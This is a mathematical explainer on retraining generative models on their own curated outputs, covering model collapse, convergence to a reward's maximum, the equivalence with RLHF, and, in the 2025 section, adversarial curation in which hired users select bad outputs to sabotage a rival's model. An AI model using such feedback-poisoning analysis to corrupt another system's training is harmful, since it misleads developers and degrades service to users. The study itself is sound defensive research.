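# Retraining on curated data: when the loop converges to the true reward's maximum and when it drifts away

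## The retraining loop and what was known before selection was studied

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and draws new examples from it. In a retraining loop, often called a self-consuming loop, each model supplies training data for its successor. Usually the outputs are also curated, meaning that something selects which ones go into the next round. The selector may be a user who keeps one picture out of several, a reward model (a second program that predicts human preferences), or a program that checks answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a loop whose selection follows a single reward moves to the maximum of that reward. If part of the selection follows something else, through error, bias or manipulation, the loop may still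 reach that maximum, or it may drift away.

Some models are trained on model outputs unintentionally. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) shows that LAION-5B, a web-scale image collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contains pictures made by several older generators. In other cases, developers choose generated data because they are convenient, because they can protect privacy when the real data are medical records, and because real data for the largest models are running short.

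Midjourney, a commercial image generator used through the chat service Discord, shows clearly where selection enters the loop. It returns four images for each prompt, and users can then enlarge the ones they prefer, according to *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024). For *JourneyDB* (2023), Sun, Pan and colleagues downloaded the public chat and collected 4,692,751 images with their prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only enlarged images, so it leaves out the pictures that users passed over. Sun and colleagues built it to test how well models understand generated images, not as a step in a retraining loop. But the dataset is public, and a generator trained on it learns from images that users selected.

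### How a selector chooses

The model's distribution at round t is p_t, so p_t(x) is the probability that the model produces output x. The starting model, p_0, has learned from real data. The true reward r scores every output by how well it satisfies what people want from the model. In each round, the model draws K outputs independently from p_t, and the selector keeps one. K is the pool size, which is four for Midjourney.

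For the choice itself Ferbach and colleagues use a generalised form of the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, adopt the same rule:

probability of keeping x_k = e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)]

The quantity e^r is the exponential reward. If a pool has four pictures, A to D, with true rewards 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, their exponential rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. These add up to 10, so the user keeps A, the worst picture, with probability 10%, B with 20%, C with 30% and D with 40%.

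Only differences in reward affect the chances of selection, because adding the same constant to all four rewards multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same number. Doubling every reward doubles those differences, so the exponentials become 1, 4, 9 and 16, and D's chance rises to 53%. The selector therefore favors higher-reward options more strongly as the spread in r grows, and picks almost at random when the spread is small.

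The rule is a convenient modelling choice. It implies that the odds of choosing one picture over another do not depend on what else is in the pool. Real users probably violate this whenever a pool holds two nearly identical pictures, because the two would split the votes.

### Variance, covariance and correlation

The theorems track the average of e^r over the model's outputs, which is 2.5 in the pool above. The average for the picture that the user keeps is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.0, a gain of 0.5. For any pool under this choice rule, the gain equals the variance of e^r divided by its mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.25, and 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.5. Four equally good pictures would have zero variance, so choosing among them would gain nothing.

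When a user's selections do not follow the true reward r, the score behind them is called the deviating reward, r~. The key is whether e^r and e^r~ rise together, which covariance measures. Covariance is the average, over all pictures, of the difference between e^r and its mean multiplied by the difference between e^r~ and its mean. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), which puts it between −1 and 1. The table compares a user who follows the true reward with a biased user, whose taste differs slightly from the true reward, and a hostile user.

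| | True reward: e^r | Biased user: e^r~ | Hostile user: e^r~ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Picture B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Picture C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Picture D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Covariance with e^r | 1.25 (the variance) | 0.75 | −1.0 |
| Correlation with e^r | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average e^r of the picture kept | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The biased user does not care about the true reward but still raises its average from 2.5 to 2.8. The hostile user lowers it to 2.1. In both cases the change equals the covariance divided by the mean of e^r~, so for a single choice the sign of the covariance determines whether the average rises or falls.

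The size of the covariance means little unless one knows the scale of the rewards. Adding 2.3 to every value of r~ changes none of that user's choices, but it multiplies e^r~, and therefore the covariance, by about ten, while the correlation stays the same. Both measures also depend on what the model currently produces. Suppose the model improves until it makes only C and D, in equal shares. The biased user ranks those two in the wrong order, so the correlation falls from 0.6 across the four pictures to −1, although neither reward has changed.

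### The idealisation behind the theorems

In practice, developers collect a finite number of selected outputs and adjust the next model's parameters until it gives those outputs high probability. The theorems on selection assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. Under these assumptions, the distribution that gives the data the highest average log-probability is the distribution of the data itself, so p_{t+1} is exactly the distribution of the selected outputs. Developers may also mix in data from a fixed reference distribution, such as the original real data. If a fraction α of each round's training data comes from there (the reference share), p_{t+1} is α times the reference distribution plus (1 − α) times the distribution of selected outputs.

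This strong assumption affects how to read the results. Selection in the ideal loop only reweights what the model already produces. An output with probability zero under p_0 can enter only through the reference data, and without such data "the maximum of the reward" means the best that the starting model could already make. Real networks generalise, so after training on good pictures they may produce pictures that were not in any pool, some better and some worse.

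Without selection, the ideal loop leaves the distribution unchanged, so p_{t+1} = p_t at every step. Findings about retraining loops up to early 2024 therefore concerned the errors that the selection theorems assume to be zero.

### Loops without selection

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024; earlier version 2023) traces the decline to three sources of error: a finite number of samples, a model family that cannot express every distribution, and an imperfect training procedure. The paper treats the error from finite sampling as primary, and this error disappears as the number of samples grows without limit.

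Retraining on a finite number of samples reduces variety by chance alone, without any preference among outputs. If the model draws M samples per round, an output with probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it fails to appear in a round, it is lost for good because the next model's training data no longer contain it, so rare outputs disappear first. The process can stop only when a single output is left, and each output's chance of being the one left equals its original probability.

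A simple example shows how much sample size matters. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to some data, draw n samples from it, fit another to those samples, and repeat. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors multiply from round to round, and the spread shrinks towards zero. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected spread falls at least geometrically, and more slowly when n is larger. In one dimension, after a hundred rounds, the expected standard deviation is about 6% of its starting value with ten samples per round and about 78% with a hundred.

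Language models also got worse. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on text from the preceding model. The model fine-tuned on real text had a perplexity of 34 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text). When no original data was kept, the perplexity of later generations was 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

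Researchers disagreed about how much real data a loop needs, and of what kind. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in each generation and compared three kinds of training data. On purely synthetic data, either quality or diversity fell within a few generations, and in one series of face generators a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. Adding the same fixed set of real images every time only delayed the decline, but adding enough fresh real images prevented it. They named the decline Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

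Bertrand and colleagues noted that they had reached a different conclusion about fixed real data. They proved that a loop starting close enough to the best available model returns to it without any fresh data, provided the model family fits the real data well and the reference share is high enough. Their proof requires a reference share above two thirds even when the fit is perfect, though this condition is sufficient and perhaps not necessary. In their experiments, one diffusion model stayed stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with as much generated as real data. On a set of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Ferbach and colleagues later removed the two-thirds limit for model families that come close enough to the data. With a perfect fit, any fixed reference share above zero is enough.

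A third answer was to keep all the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies replaced old data with new in each round, while data on the internet accumulate. They compared the two exactly for linear regression. If the test error after the first fit is one unit, the error after n rounds is n units with replacement and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² units with accumulation. The terms shrink because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they are added, which scales their contribution to the squared error by 1/i². After ten rounds the error is 10 units with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation, and with accumulation it never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The larger training set alone does not explain the difference, because the error still grows without bound, though only logarithmically,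 when a purely synthetic set grows at the same pace.

Their experiments mostly agree. Language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, got worse under replacement but not under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a variational autoencoder, a type of image model, trained to generate faces, the error kept rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

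The disagreement is partly about definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues call a loop MAD if its expected distance from the real data grows over the generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, reserve "collapse" for error that grows without limit. An error that rises from 1 unit towards a limit of 1.64 meets the first definition but not the second. The second seems more useful for deciding whether to keep old data, but avoiding collapse in this sense gives little reassurance about rare outputs, which barely affect an average error.

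Later work mostly assumes that models degrade when repeatedly retrained only on synthetic data, and studies how fast this happens or how to counter it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies the speed. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training loss to counter the decline, and *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) uses filters. *Anchored or Drifting* (June 2026), a paper on privacy auditing, still cites as background that models degrade without enough fresh real data.

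Some of this work touched on selection. Alemohammad and colleagues modelled people cherry-picking good images as sampling closer to the model's most typical outputs. Quality then held up, but diversity fell faster. Because no outside preference entered the loop, it could not move towards anything the model did not already tend to produce. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, corrected outputs before retraining by running generated human movements through a physics simulator, and avoided collapse even with as much synthetic as real data. This resembles selection, except that a corrector changes outputs instead of choosing among them. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) lists using a verifier to select synthetic data, alongside adding fresh real data, as a known way to prevent the decline. Gerstgrasser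 and colleagues left human filtering of outputs to future work. None of these studies of unselected loops could show where p_t goes when a selector with its own preferences decides, in every round, which outputs the next model learns from.

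## 2024: selection by one reward leads to that reward's maximum

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if every selection in the loop follows the true reward and no reference data are added, the average of e^r rises in every round and approaches the highest value that the starting model's outputs allow. Their proof relies on a short formula for how one round of selection changes the model.

### One round of selection

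Take a single output x and consider the chance that the selector keeps it. It fills the first place in the pool with probability p_t(x). Whether the selector then keeps it depends on the other K − 1 outputs, which are random draws from the same model, so we average over them. Each of the K places contributes the same amount, which gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average of K · e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_{K−1})]

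One round multiplies the probability of x by H(x), which grows with the reward of x. H(x) cannot exceed K, because the selector keeps x with a probability of at most 1. With pairs (K = 2), an output's probability can therefore at most double in a round. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small pool as a regulariser, meaning that it limits how far training moves the model.

The formula becomes simpler as the pool grows. If we divide the top and the bottom of the fraction by K, the contribution of x itself to the bottom disappears, and the rest approaches the average of e^r over the model's outputs, written E_t[e^r]. In the large-pool limit,

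p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E_t[e^r]

Every round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and then divides by a number that is the same for all outputs. After t rounds,

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}

where the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". The state of the loop thus depends only on the starting model, the reward and the number of rounds. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling the number of rounds.

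Suppose a model has two possible outputs with rewards 1 and 0, and it produces the better one, x, 10% of the time. With a large pool, the weight of x rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e = 0.272 while the other output's weight stays at 0.9, so the new share of x is 0.272 / 1.172, or 23.2%. With pairs, x is compared with an equally good output 10% of the time, and the selector keeps it with probability 1/2. The other 90% of the time, the selector keeps it with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. So H = 2 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.731) = 1.42, and the share rises only to 14.2%. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares.

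| Rounds | Pairs (K = 2) | Four outputs (K = 4) | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.2% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 46.3% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 79.6% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

All three columns converge to the same limit, but after five rounds the model trained on pairs still makes the worse output more than half the time. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) expresses the finite-pool update as the large-pool update plus an error with a known bound. The table suggests that, for pools as small as Midjourney's, this error is too large to ignore in the first few rounds.

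### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of fitting a language model to human preferences. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs and then adjust the language model so that it earns a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If π is the adjusted model, they maximise

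E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ p_0)

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(x)/p_0(x)) over outputs x drawn from π. The regularisation strength β sets how heavily the objective penalises π for moving away from p_0.

This problem has an exact solution, π(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{r(x)/β}, because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution. The divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at this solution. Setting β = 1/t gives the formula for p_t. Ferbach and colleagues therefore call t rounds of large-pool curation equivalent to RLHF with regularisation strength 1/t. Five rounds correspond to β = 0.2, and RLHF at that strength would also give the better output in the example a share of 94.3%.

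In RLHF, developers choose the penalty coefficient β and keep it fixed. In a retraining loop, the implied β falls with each round, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, without anyone choosing to lower it. If the training data are purely synthetic, the only way to hold β at a given level is to stop retraining.

The loop also needs much less information than RLHF. In the slides *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues note that JourneyDB provides only the winning images, whereas RLHF learns from comparisons that include the losers. A developer who trains on the winners needs neither a reward function nor the probabilities the earlier model assigned. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that a growing share of curated synthetic data on the web automatically optimises preferences for future models. This is a fair reading of the mathematics,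 but the equality is between two ideal solutions. It requires a large pool and a model that fits the selected data perfectly, and neither a real retraining run nor a real RLHF run reaches its ideal exactly.

### Why the average reaches the maximum

With a large pool, the average of e^r after a round equals E_t[e^r · e^r] / E_t[e^r]. Subtracting the old average gives the exact gain:

E_{t+1}[e^r] − E_t[e^r] = Var_t(e^r) / E_t[e^r]

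This is the same identity as for the four pictures A to D, because a very large pool has the same make-up as the model's overall output. In the two-output example, e^r has a variance of 0.266 and a mean of 1.172, so the first round raises the mean by 0.266/1.172 = 0.227.

For a finite pool, Ferbach and colleagues derived a lower bound by comparing the outputs two at a time. If the exponential rewards in a pool are a_1 to a_K, the choice raises their average by the sum of (a_i − a_j)² over all pairs, divided by K times the sum of the a's. Two independent draws from the model have an average squared difference of twice the variance, and a pool contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The sum of the a's is at most K · e^{r\*}, where r\* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Putting these together,

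E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + (K − 1)/K · Var_t(e^r) / e^{r\*}

Some inequality signs in the published appendix's version of this derivation are reversed, but the result is correct. For pairs in the example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.049 in the first round, and the true gain is 0.071.

An average that keeps rising could still level off below the maximum if the best outputs became rarer while the model settled on mediocre ones, because the variance, and with it the gain, would then shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out with a lemma on near-optimal outputs, those whose reward lies within some small distance of r\*. If a pool of K contains k of them, a random choice would keep one with probability k/K. A selector who follows the reward keeps one at least that often, because each near-optimal output carries more weight than any of the others. In the pool of pictures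 A to D, for instance, C and D make up half the pool but receive 70% of the choices. The probability of near-optimal outputs therefore never falls, and if they made up a fraction δ of the starting model's outputs, they make up at least δ in every later round. The same argument works for any reward threshold, so the plain average of r cannot fall either.

At least a fraction δ of outputs have an e^r within ε of the maximum, e^{r\*}. As long as the average of e^r is more than 2ε below the maximum, these outputs are at least ε above the average, so the variance is at least ε²δ and each round raises the average by at least a fixed amount. This can happen in only a finite number of rounds, because the average can never exceed e^{r\*}. The average therefore gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. The gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and each gain is at least proportional to that round's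 variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and must go to zero.

The argument establishes where the loop ends but gives only a loose bound on how long it takes to get there. For the example with pairs and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum gain is so small that the proof shows only that the average comes within 0.2 of its maximum in at most about 7,300 rounds, when the loop actually needs ten.

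The assumption that a highest reward exists is necessary. If the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, there is no r\*, and every large-pool round moves the whole distribution up by 1. The mean reward then rises without limit, while the variance stays at 1. Ferbach and colleagues consider a bounded reward reasonable for images, because pixel values are bounded and a continuous reward over a closed, bounded set has a maximum.

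### When the whole distribution converges

A stronger claim is that the distribution p_t itself converges. The candidate limit is p\*, the starting distribution restricted to outputs with reward exactly r\* and rescaled so that its probabilities add to 1. Selection treats outputs with equal reward alike, so those at the maximum keep their original proportions. For example, if the starting model made two maximum-reward pictures in a ratio of three to one, the final model makes them in that ratio too.

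Because of this, the KL divergence from p\* to p_t reduces to −log P_t(r = r\*), which depends only on the share of outputs at the maximum. In the example, the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.06 over five large-pool rounds. Ferbach and colleagues proved that it goes to zero under the extra condition that the starting model gives positive probability to the maximum itself, not only to outputs near it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis* confirms the limit from a more general starting point.

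*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows raters to differ from one another. When they don't differ, the model has the same limit p\*, and the KL divergence never increases from one round to the next.

The condition fails whenever a single ideal output lies in a continuum of slightly worse ones. Suppose the starting rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can get arbitrarily close to 1, but it has zero probability of hitting 1 exactly in any round. The average reward still approaches 1, but the distribution has no p\* to converge to.

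### How fast the loop gets there

The large-pool formula implies a rate of convergence for this loop, though Ferbach and colleagues don't give one. If the best reward exceeds all others by at least Δ, each round multiplies the odds of a worse output against a best one by at most e^{−Δ}, so convergence is geometric. In the example the gap is 1, so odds of 9 to 1 against the better output become about 16 to 1 in its favour after five rounds.

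With smaller pools, the share of bad outputs also shrinks geometrically near the end, but more slowly. In the example, once nearly all outputs are good, a round with pairs leaves 54% of the remaining bad ones, compared with 37% for a large pool. The difference is greater at the beginning if the best output is very rare. If it starts at one in a million and the selector always prefers it, its share with pairs is only 41% after 19 rounds and passes one half in the 20th.

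Without a gap, progress is much slower. If the starting rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average shortfall after t large-pool rounds is about 1/t, or 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.01 after a hundred. Halving the shortfall requires doubling the total number of rounds, because the gain in each round is proportional to the variance, which shrinks along with the shortfall.

The constant in front of 1/t depends on how rare near-perfect outputs are. If quality depends on d independent features and the reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal, the shortfall is about d/(2t). With 100 features, a hundred rounds still leave the average half a unit of reward below the maximum. And when the outputs are already almost equal in reward, a pool of K moves the model only (K − 1)/K times as far as a large pool, so pairs take twice as long. For images and text, where quality usually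 varies by degrees, I would expect

 the 1/t case to be the more realistic of the two.

### Experiments on purely synthetic data

Ferbach and colleagues ran their first tests on points in a plane. They trained a diffusion model on eight clusters and retrained it from scratch in each of eight rounds. Each round, they generated 10,000 points and kept 5,000 through choices between pairs. The reward was zero within distance 1 of one cluster's centre and fell by 10 for every unit of distance beyond that. The model ended up producing only that cluster. They made the reward flat around the centre because the theory predicts that the cluster would shrink towards a single best point if there were one. In a similar run on two crescent shapes, the reward was a classifier's probability for one crescent, and the model ended up producing only that crescent.

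For images, the researchers used a flow-based generator trained on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. If each image entered only one pool, each pool held 20. A separate classifier with a test accuracy of 92.39% supplied the reward, so no people took part. Retraining from scratch would have taken about 20 hours per round, so the researchers fine-tuned the existing model.

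In one experiment, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier assigned to the class "aeroplane". Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to generating aeroplanes. Wei and Zhang later saw the same shift towards aeroplanes under honest selection on CIFAR-10, where they were the most preferred class.

The aeroplane share rose, as the theory predicts, but more slowly. An image classified with certainty as an aeroplane has a reward of 5, and one classified with certainty as something else has a reward of 0, so the selector gives the first 148 times as much weight. Starting from 10% aeroplanes, the ideal loop would reach 94% in one round with a large pool, and about 82% with pools of 20. In the experiment, the share reached its maximum only towards the end of the ten rounds. A plausible explanation is that limited fine-tuning moves the model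 only part of the way towards the selected images. Also, the classifier's probabilities for many generated images are less extreme than this calculation assumes.

The other experiment is more instructive because its reward was not designed to favour any class. The reward was fifteen times the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to the most likely class. Over twenty rounds the average confidence rose, as the theory predicts, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. Three independent runs gave similar curves. The classifier recognises some classes more easily than others, and selection compounds the difference. If every image of one class scored 0.01 higher in confidence than every image of another, the reward difference would be 0.15, and after twenty large-pool rounds the ratio of the first class to the second would have grown by a factor of e³, about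 20.

Ferbach and colleagues also measured image quality. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, got much worse in both experiments. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, improved. Recall, roughly the share of real images that the generator can still match, fell. The researchers attribute most of the worsening in distance to the unequal classes rather than to poorer images, which fits the rise in precision. In loops without selection, by contrast, the images themselves could deteriorate.

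### What "optimises preferences" leaves out

The 2024 paper's theorem supports the claim in its title that the loop optimises human preferences, but only where preference means the reward given to each individual output. A user who likes a picture of an aeroplane may not want a generator that makes nothing else, and a score for individual pictures cannot represent that preference.

How much variety the model loses depends on how many different outputs share the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a reward that was equally high on four separate discs in the plane. The variance of the reward went to zero, as it must, but the model kept producing points in all four discs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* places more emphasis on the danger of losing variety, and describes a model under a fixed reward as tending to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.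 The two accounts are compatible, but exact ties are probably rare when the reward summarises the tastes of many people.

Even a small majority preference then leads to nearly uniform output. Suppose a generator makes cats and dogs equally often, and users shown one of each keep the cat 60% of the time. If users choose from pairs, cats make up 55% of the output after one round, 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty, even though 40% of users would still choose the dog. RLHF with a weak penalty has the same tendency. Ferbach and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found in 2023 that RLHF made a language model's outputs less diverse than those of the supervised model it started from.

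The "maximum" is also only the highest reward among outputs the starting model could already produce. If those outputs are all equally mediocre, selection changes nothing, because a distribution is a fixed point of the loop exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. Finite samples limit the loop further. An excellent picture with a probability of one in a million eventually becomes dominant in the ideal loop, but it has a 95% chance of not appearing in a round of 50,000 images.

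The reward reflects the preferences of whoever selects the data. The makers of LAION-Aesthetics selected it from LAION-5B using a reward model trained on ratings of generated pictures. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of those ratings that the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB. Their theorem applies to such a group only if one reward describes all its choices. They left open what happens when selectors follow several rewards whose maxima lie in different places.

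## 2025: part of the selection follows another reward

The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues covers a loop in which one reward describes every choice. In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Wei and Zhang asked what happens when a share of the choices follows a different reward. Their motivating case is sabotage between two companies that run competing generators for similar users. One company hires people to use the rival's service and select outputs that ordinary users would pass over, for example by repeatedly "liking" low-quality content. The rival then trains its next model on these choices along with the genuine ones. The saboteurs need no access to the rival's servers or data, because any user can vote for or choose an output.

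The mathematics uses only the share of selections that deviate and the score those selections follow, not the motive behind them, so it applies equally to a careless user, a rater with unusual taste, or a reward model with a systematic error.

### Two rewards in one pool

The true reward r governs a fraction 1 − φ of the selections, and the deviating reward r~ governs the remaining fraction φ, the deviating share. Wei and Zhang use the same choice rule for both groups:

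probability of keeping x_k = (1 − φ) · e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)] + φ · e^r~(x_k) / [e^r~(x_1) + … + e^r~(x_K)]

Pictures A to D from the earlier example have exponential rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the hostile user's e^r~ for them is 4, 3, 1 and 2. If the hostile user makes a fifth of the selections, the chance of keeping A, the worst picture, rises from 10% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The chance of keeping D falls from 40% to 36%.

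In this model, both φ and r~ may change from round to round, so the model can represent an attacker who adapts to each new version of the rival's generator. Within a round, however, the chance that a selection deviates is the same for every pool. This assumption would fail if hired users looked for the prompts where they could do the most damage, or if raters made mistakes mainly on difficult comparisons.

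The earlier argument about one round of selection carries over with one extra term. For a given pool size, H(x) is the factor by which honest selection multiplies the probability of x. Let H~(x) be the same factor computed with r~. Then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) · H(x) + φ · H~(x)]

and in the large-pool limit

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) · e^r(x) / E_t[e^r] + φ · e^r~(x) / E_t[e^r~]]

The next model is thus a mixture of the model that honest selection alone would have produced in this round and the one that deviating selection alone would have produced. This holds only for one round at a time, because in the following round both groups select from the mixture and their influences combine. With a single reward, the probability of x after t rounds is proportional to p_0(x) · e^{t·r(x)}. With two rewards, it is p_0(x) times a product of t different sums, which has no equally short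 formula.

The update also limits how much deviating users can affect any one output. Even if they never choose x, its factor is still (1 − φ) times the honest factor, because they cannot cancel other users' selections. A single blended reward, such as the average of r and r~, would give them more power, because a low enough r~(x) would make both the average and the factor for x arbitrarily low. This difference matters for Wei and Zhang's image experiments, in which a reward model trained on partly falsified comparisons makes the selections.

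### The exact change in one round

To find the new average of e^r, multiply the large-pool update by e^r(x) and average over all outputs:

E_{t+1}[e^r] = (1 − φ) · E_t[e^r · e^r] / E_t[e^r] + φ · E_t[e^r · e^r~] / E_t[e^r~]

The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, and the average of a product is the covariance plus the product of the means. Substituting both, the right-hand side contains (1 − φ) · E_t[e^r] and φ · E_t[e^r], which add up to the old average. What remains is the change:

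E_{t+1}[e^r] − E_t[e^r] = (1 − φ) · Var_t(e^r) / E_t[e^r] + φ · Cov_t(e^r, e^r~) / E_t[e^r~]

The first term is the gain from honest selection, multiplied by the fraction of selections that are honest. The second is the deviating selections' contribution, which can be positive or negative. In the example where one fifth of the selections are hostile, the average rises by 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0 / 2.5) = 0.32, from 2.5 to 2.82.

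Wei and Zhang did not include this equation, although it follows in two lines from their large-pool update. They gave upper and lower bounds instead, which don't show the role of the spread of the two rewards.

That becomes visible after a change of units. Divide e^r by its mean, so that the average output scores 1, and do the same with e^r~. Let s and s~ be the standard deviations of the two rescaled quantities, and let ρ be their correlation. Rescaling does not affect the correlation. The change in the average, as a fraction of the old average, is then

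relative gain = (1 − φ) · s² + φ · ρ · s · s~ = s · [(1 − φ) · s + φ · ρ · s~]

Here s measures how much the current outputs differ in true quality, and s~ measures how sharply the deviating users distinguish between those outputs. Adding a constant to r~ changes the covariance but not s~.

If everyone selected honestly, the relative gain would be s². The product ρs~ determines how the mixed loop compares:

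- If ρs~ is greater than s, the average rises faster than under honest selection.
- If ρs~ lies between −((1 − φ)/φ) · s and s, the average still rises, but more slowly.
- If ρs~ is below −((1 − φ)/φ) · s, the average falls.

Pictures A to D give an example of each. Their average e^r is 2.5 before the round, s is 0.447, and fully honest selection would raise the average to 3.0. The table shows the new average for different kinds of deviating users and two values of φ.

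| Deviating users | ρ | s~ | ρs~ | New average, φ = 0.2 | New average, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste, twice as decisive (r~ = 2r) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Biased user | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Random clicks (r~ constant) | none | 0 | 0 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Hostile user | −0.80 | 0.45 | −0.36 | 2.82 | 2.55 |
| Always picks A | −0.77 | 1.73 | −1.34 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

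The users in the first row, whose taste matches the true reward, speed up the loop because they pick the better picture more reliably than ordinary users do. A reward model that exaggerates the differences people see would have the same effect.

The last two rows have almost the same correlation, but when the deviating users make half the selections, the average rises to 2.55 with the hostile user and falls to 2.00 with the users who always pick A. The difference comes from s~: the hostile user prefers bad pictures only mildly and often keeps a good one, so the honest half outweighs that user. The correlation determines the sign of the deviating contribution, while s, s~ and φ determine whether that contribution exceeds the honest one. Correlation alone therefore does not determine whether the average rises or falls, even in a single round.

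### Noise that only slows the loop down

At zero correlation, the relative gain is (1 − φ) · s², so the loop keeps a fraction 1 − φ of the gain it would have if all the selection followed the true reward. The simplest case is a user who clicks at random. For this user r~ is constant, so its covariance with any other quantity is zero whatever the model produces, and the clicks can never lower the average.

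If some selections are random, the model still reaches the same maximum, but more slowly. In the earlier example with two outputs of reward 1 and 0, the model starts with 10% good outputs. Five rounds of large-pool selection raise this to 94.3% if every selection follows the reward, and to 85.5% if 20% of the selections are random. Near the end, each round with random selections reduces the share of bad outputs to 0.8 × 37% + 20%, or 49%, of its previous value, compared with 37% without them.

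Other deviating rewards may be uncorrelated with the true reward in one round but correlated with it in the next, because the correlation depends on what the model currently produces. Measuring the correlation at the start of training therefore cannot establish that a biased group of raters will only add noise.

### How much hostility a fall requires

Suppose a fifth of the selections deviate and the correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. The lower threshold is then −(0.8/0.2) · s, so the average falls only if s~ is greater than 4s, meaning that the hostile users' reward varies more than four times as much across outputs as the true reward.

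Few rewards can combine this with a correlation of −1. At that correlation, e^r~ falls in a straight line as e^r rises. Since e^r~ must stay positive, a line four times as steep is possible only if the best output's e^r is less than 25% above the average. Picture D's e^r is 60% above the average, which limits s~ to 1.67 times s for any reward with a correlation of −1.

Users do more damage by giving up the perfect correlation and always choosing the worst output. With a large pool, these selections have an average e^r equal to that of the worst output, so the overall average falls when

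φ · (1 − worst / mean) > (1 − φ) · s²

where "worst" is the e^r of the worst output and "mean" is the current average. For the four pictures, the left side is 0.6φ and the right side is 0.2 · (1 − φ), so the fall begins when φ exceeds 25%. The bracket on the left is always below 1. It follows that a fifth of the users cannot lower the average in a large-pool round if s is 0.5 or more, whatever they choose.

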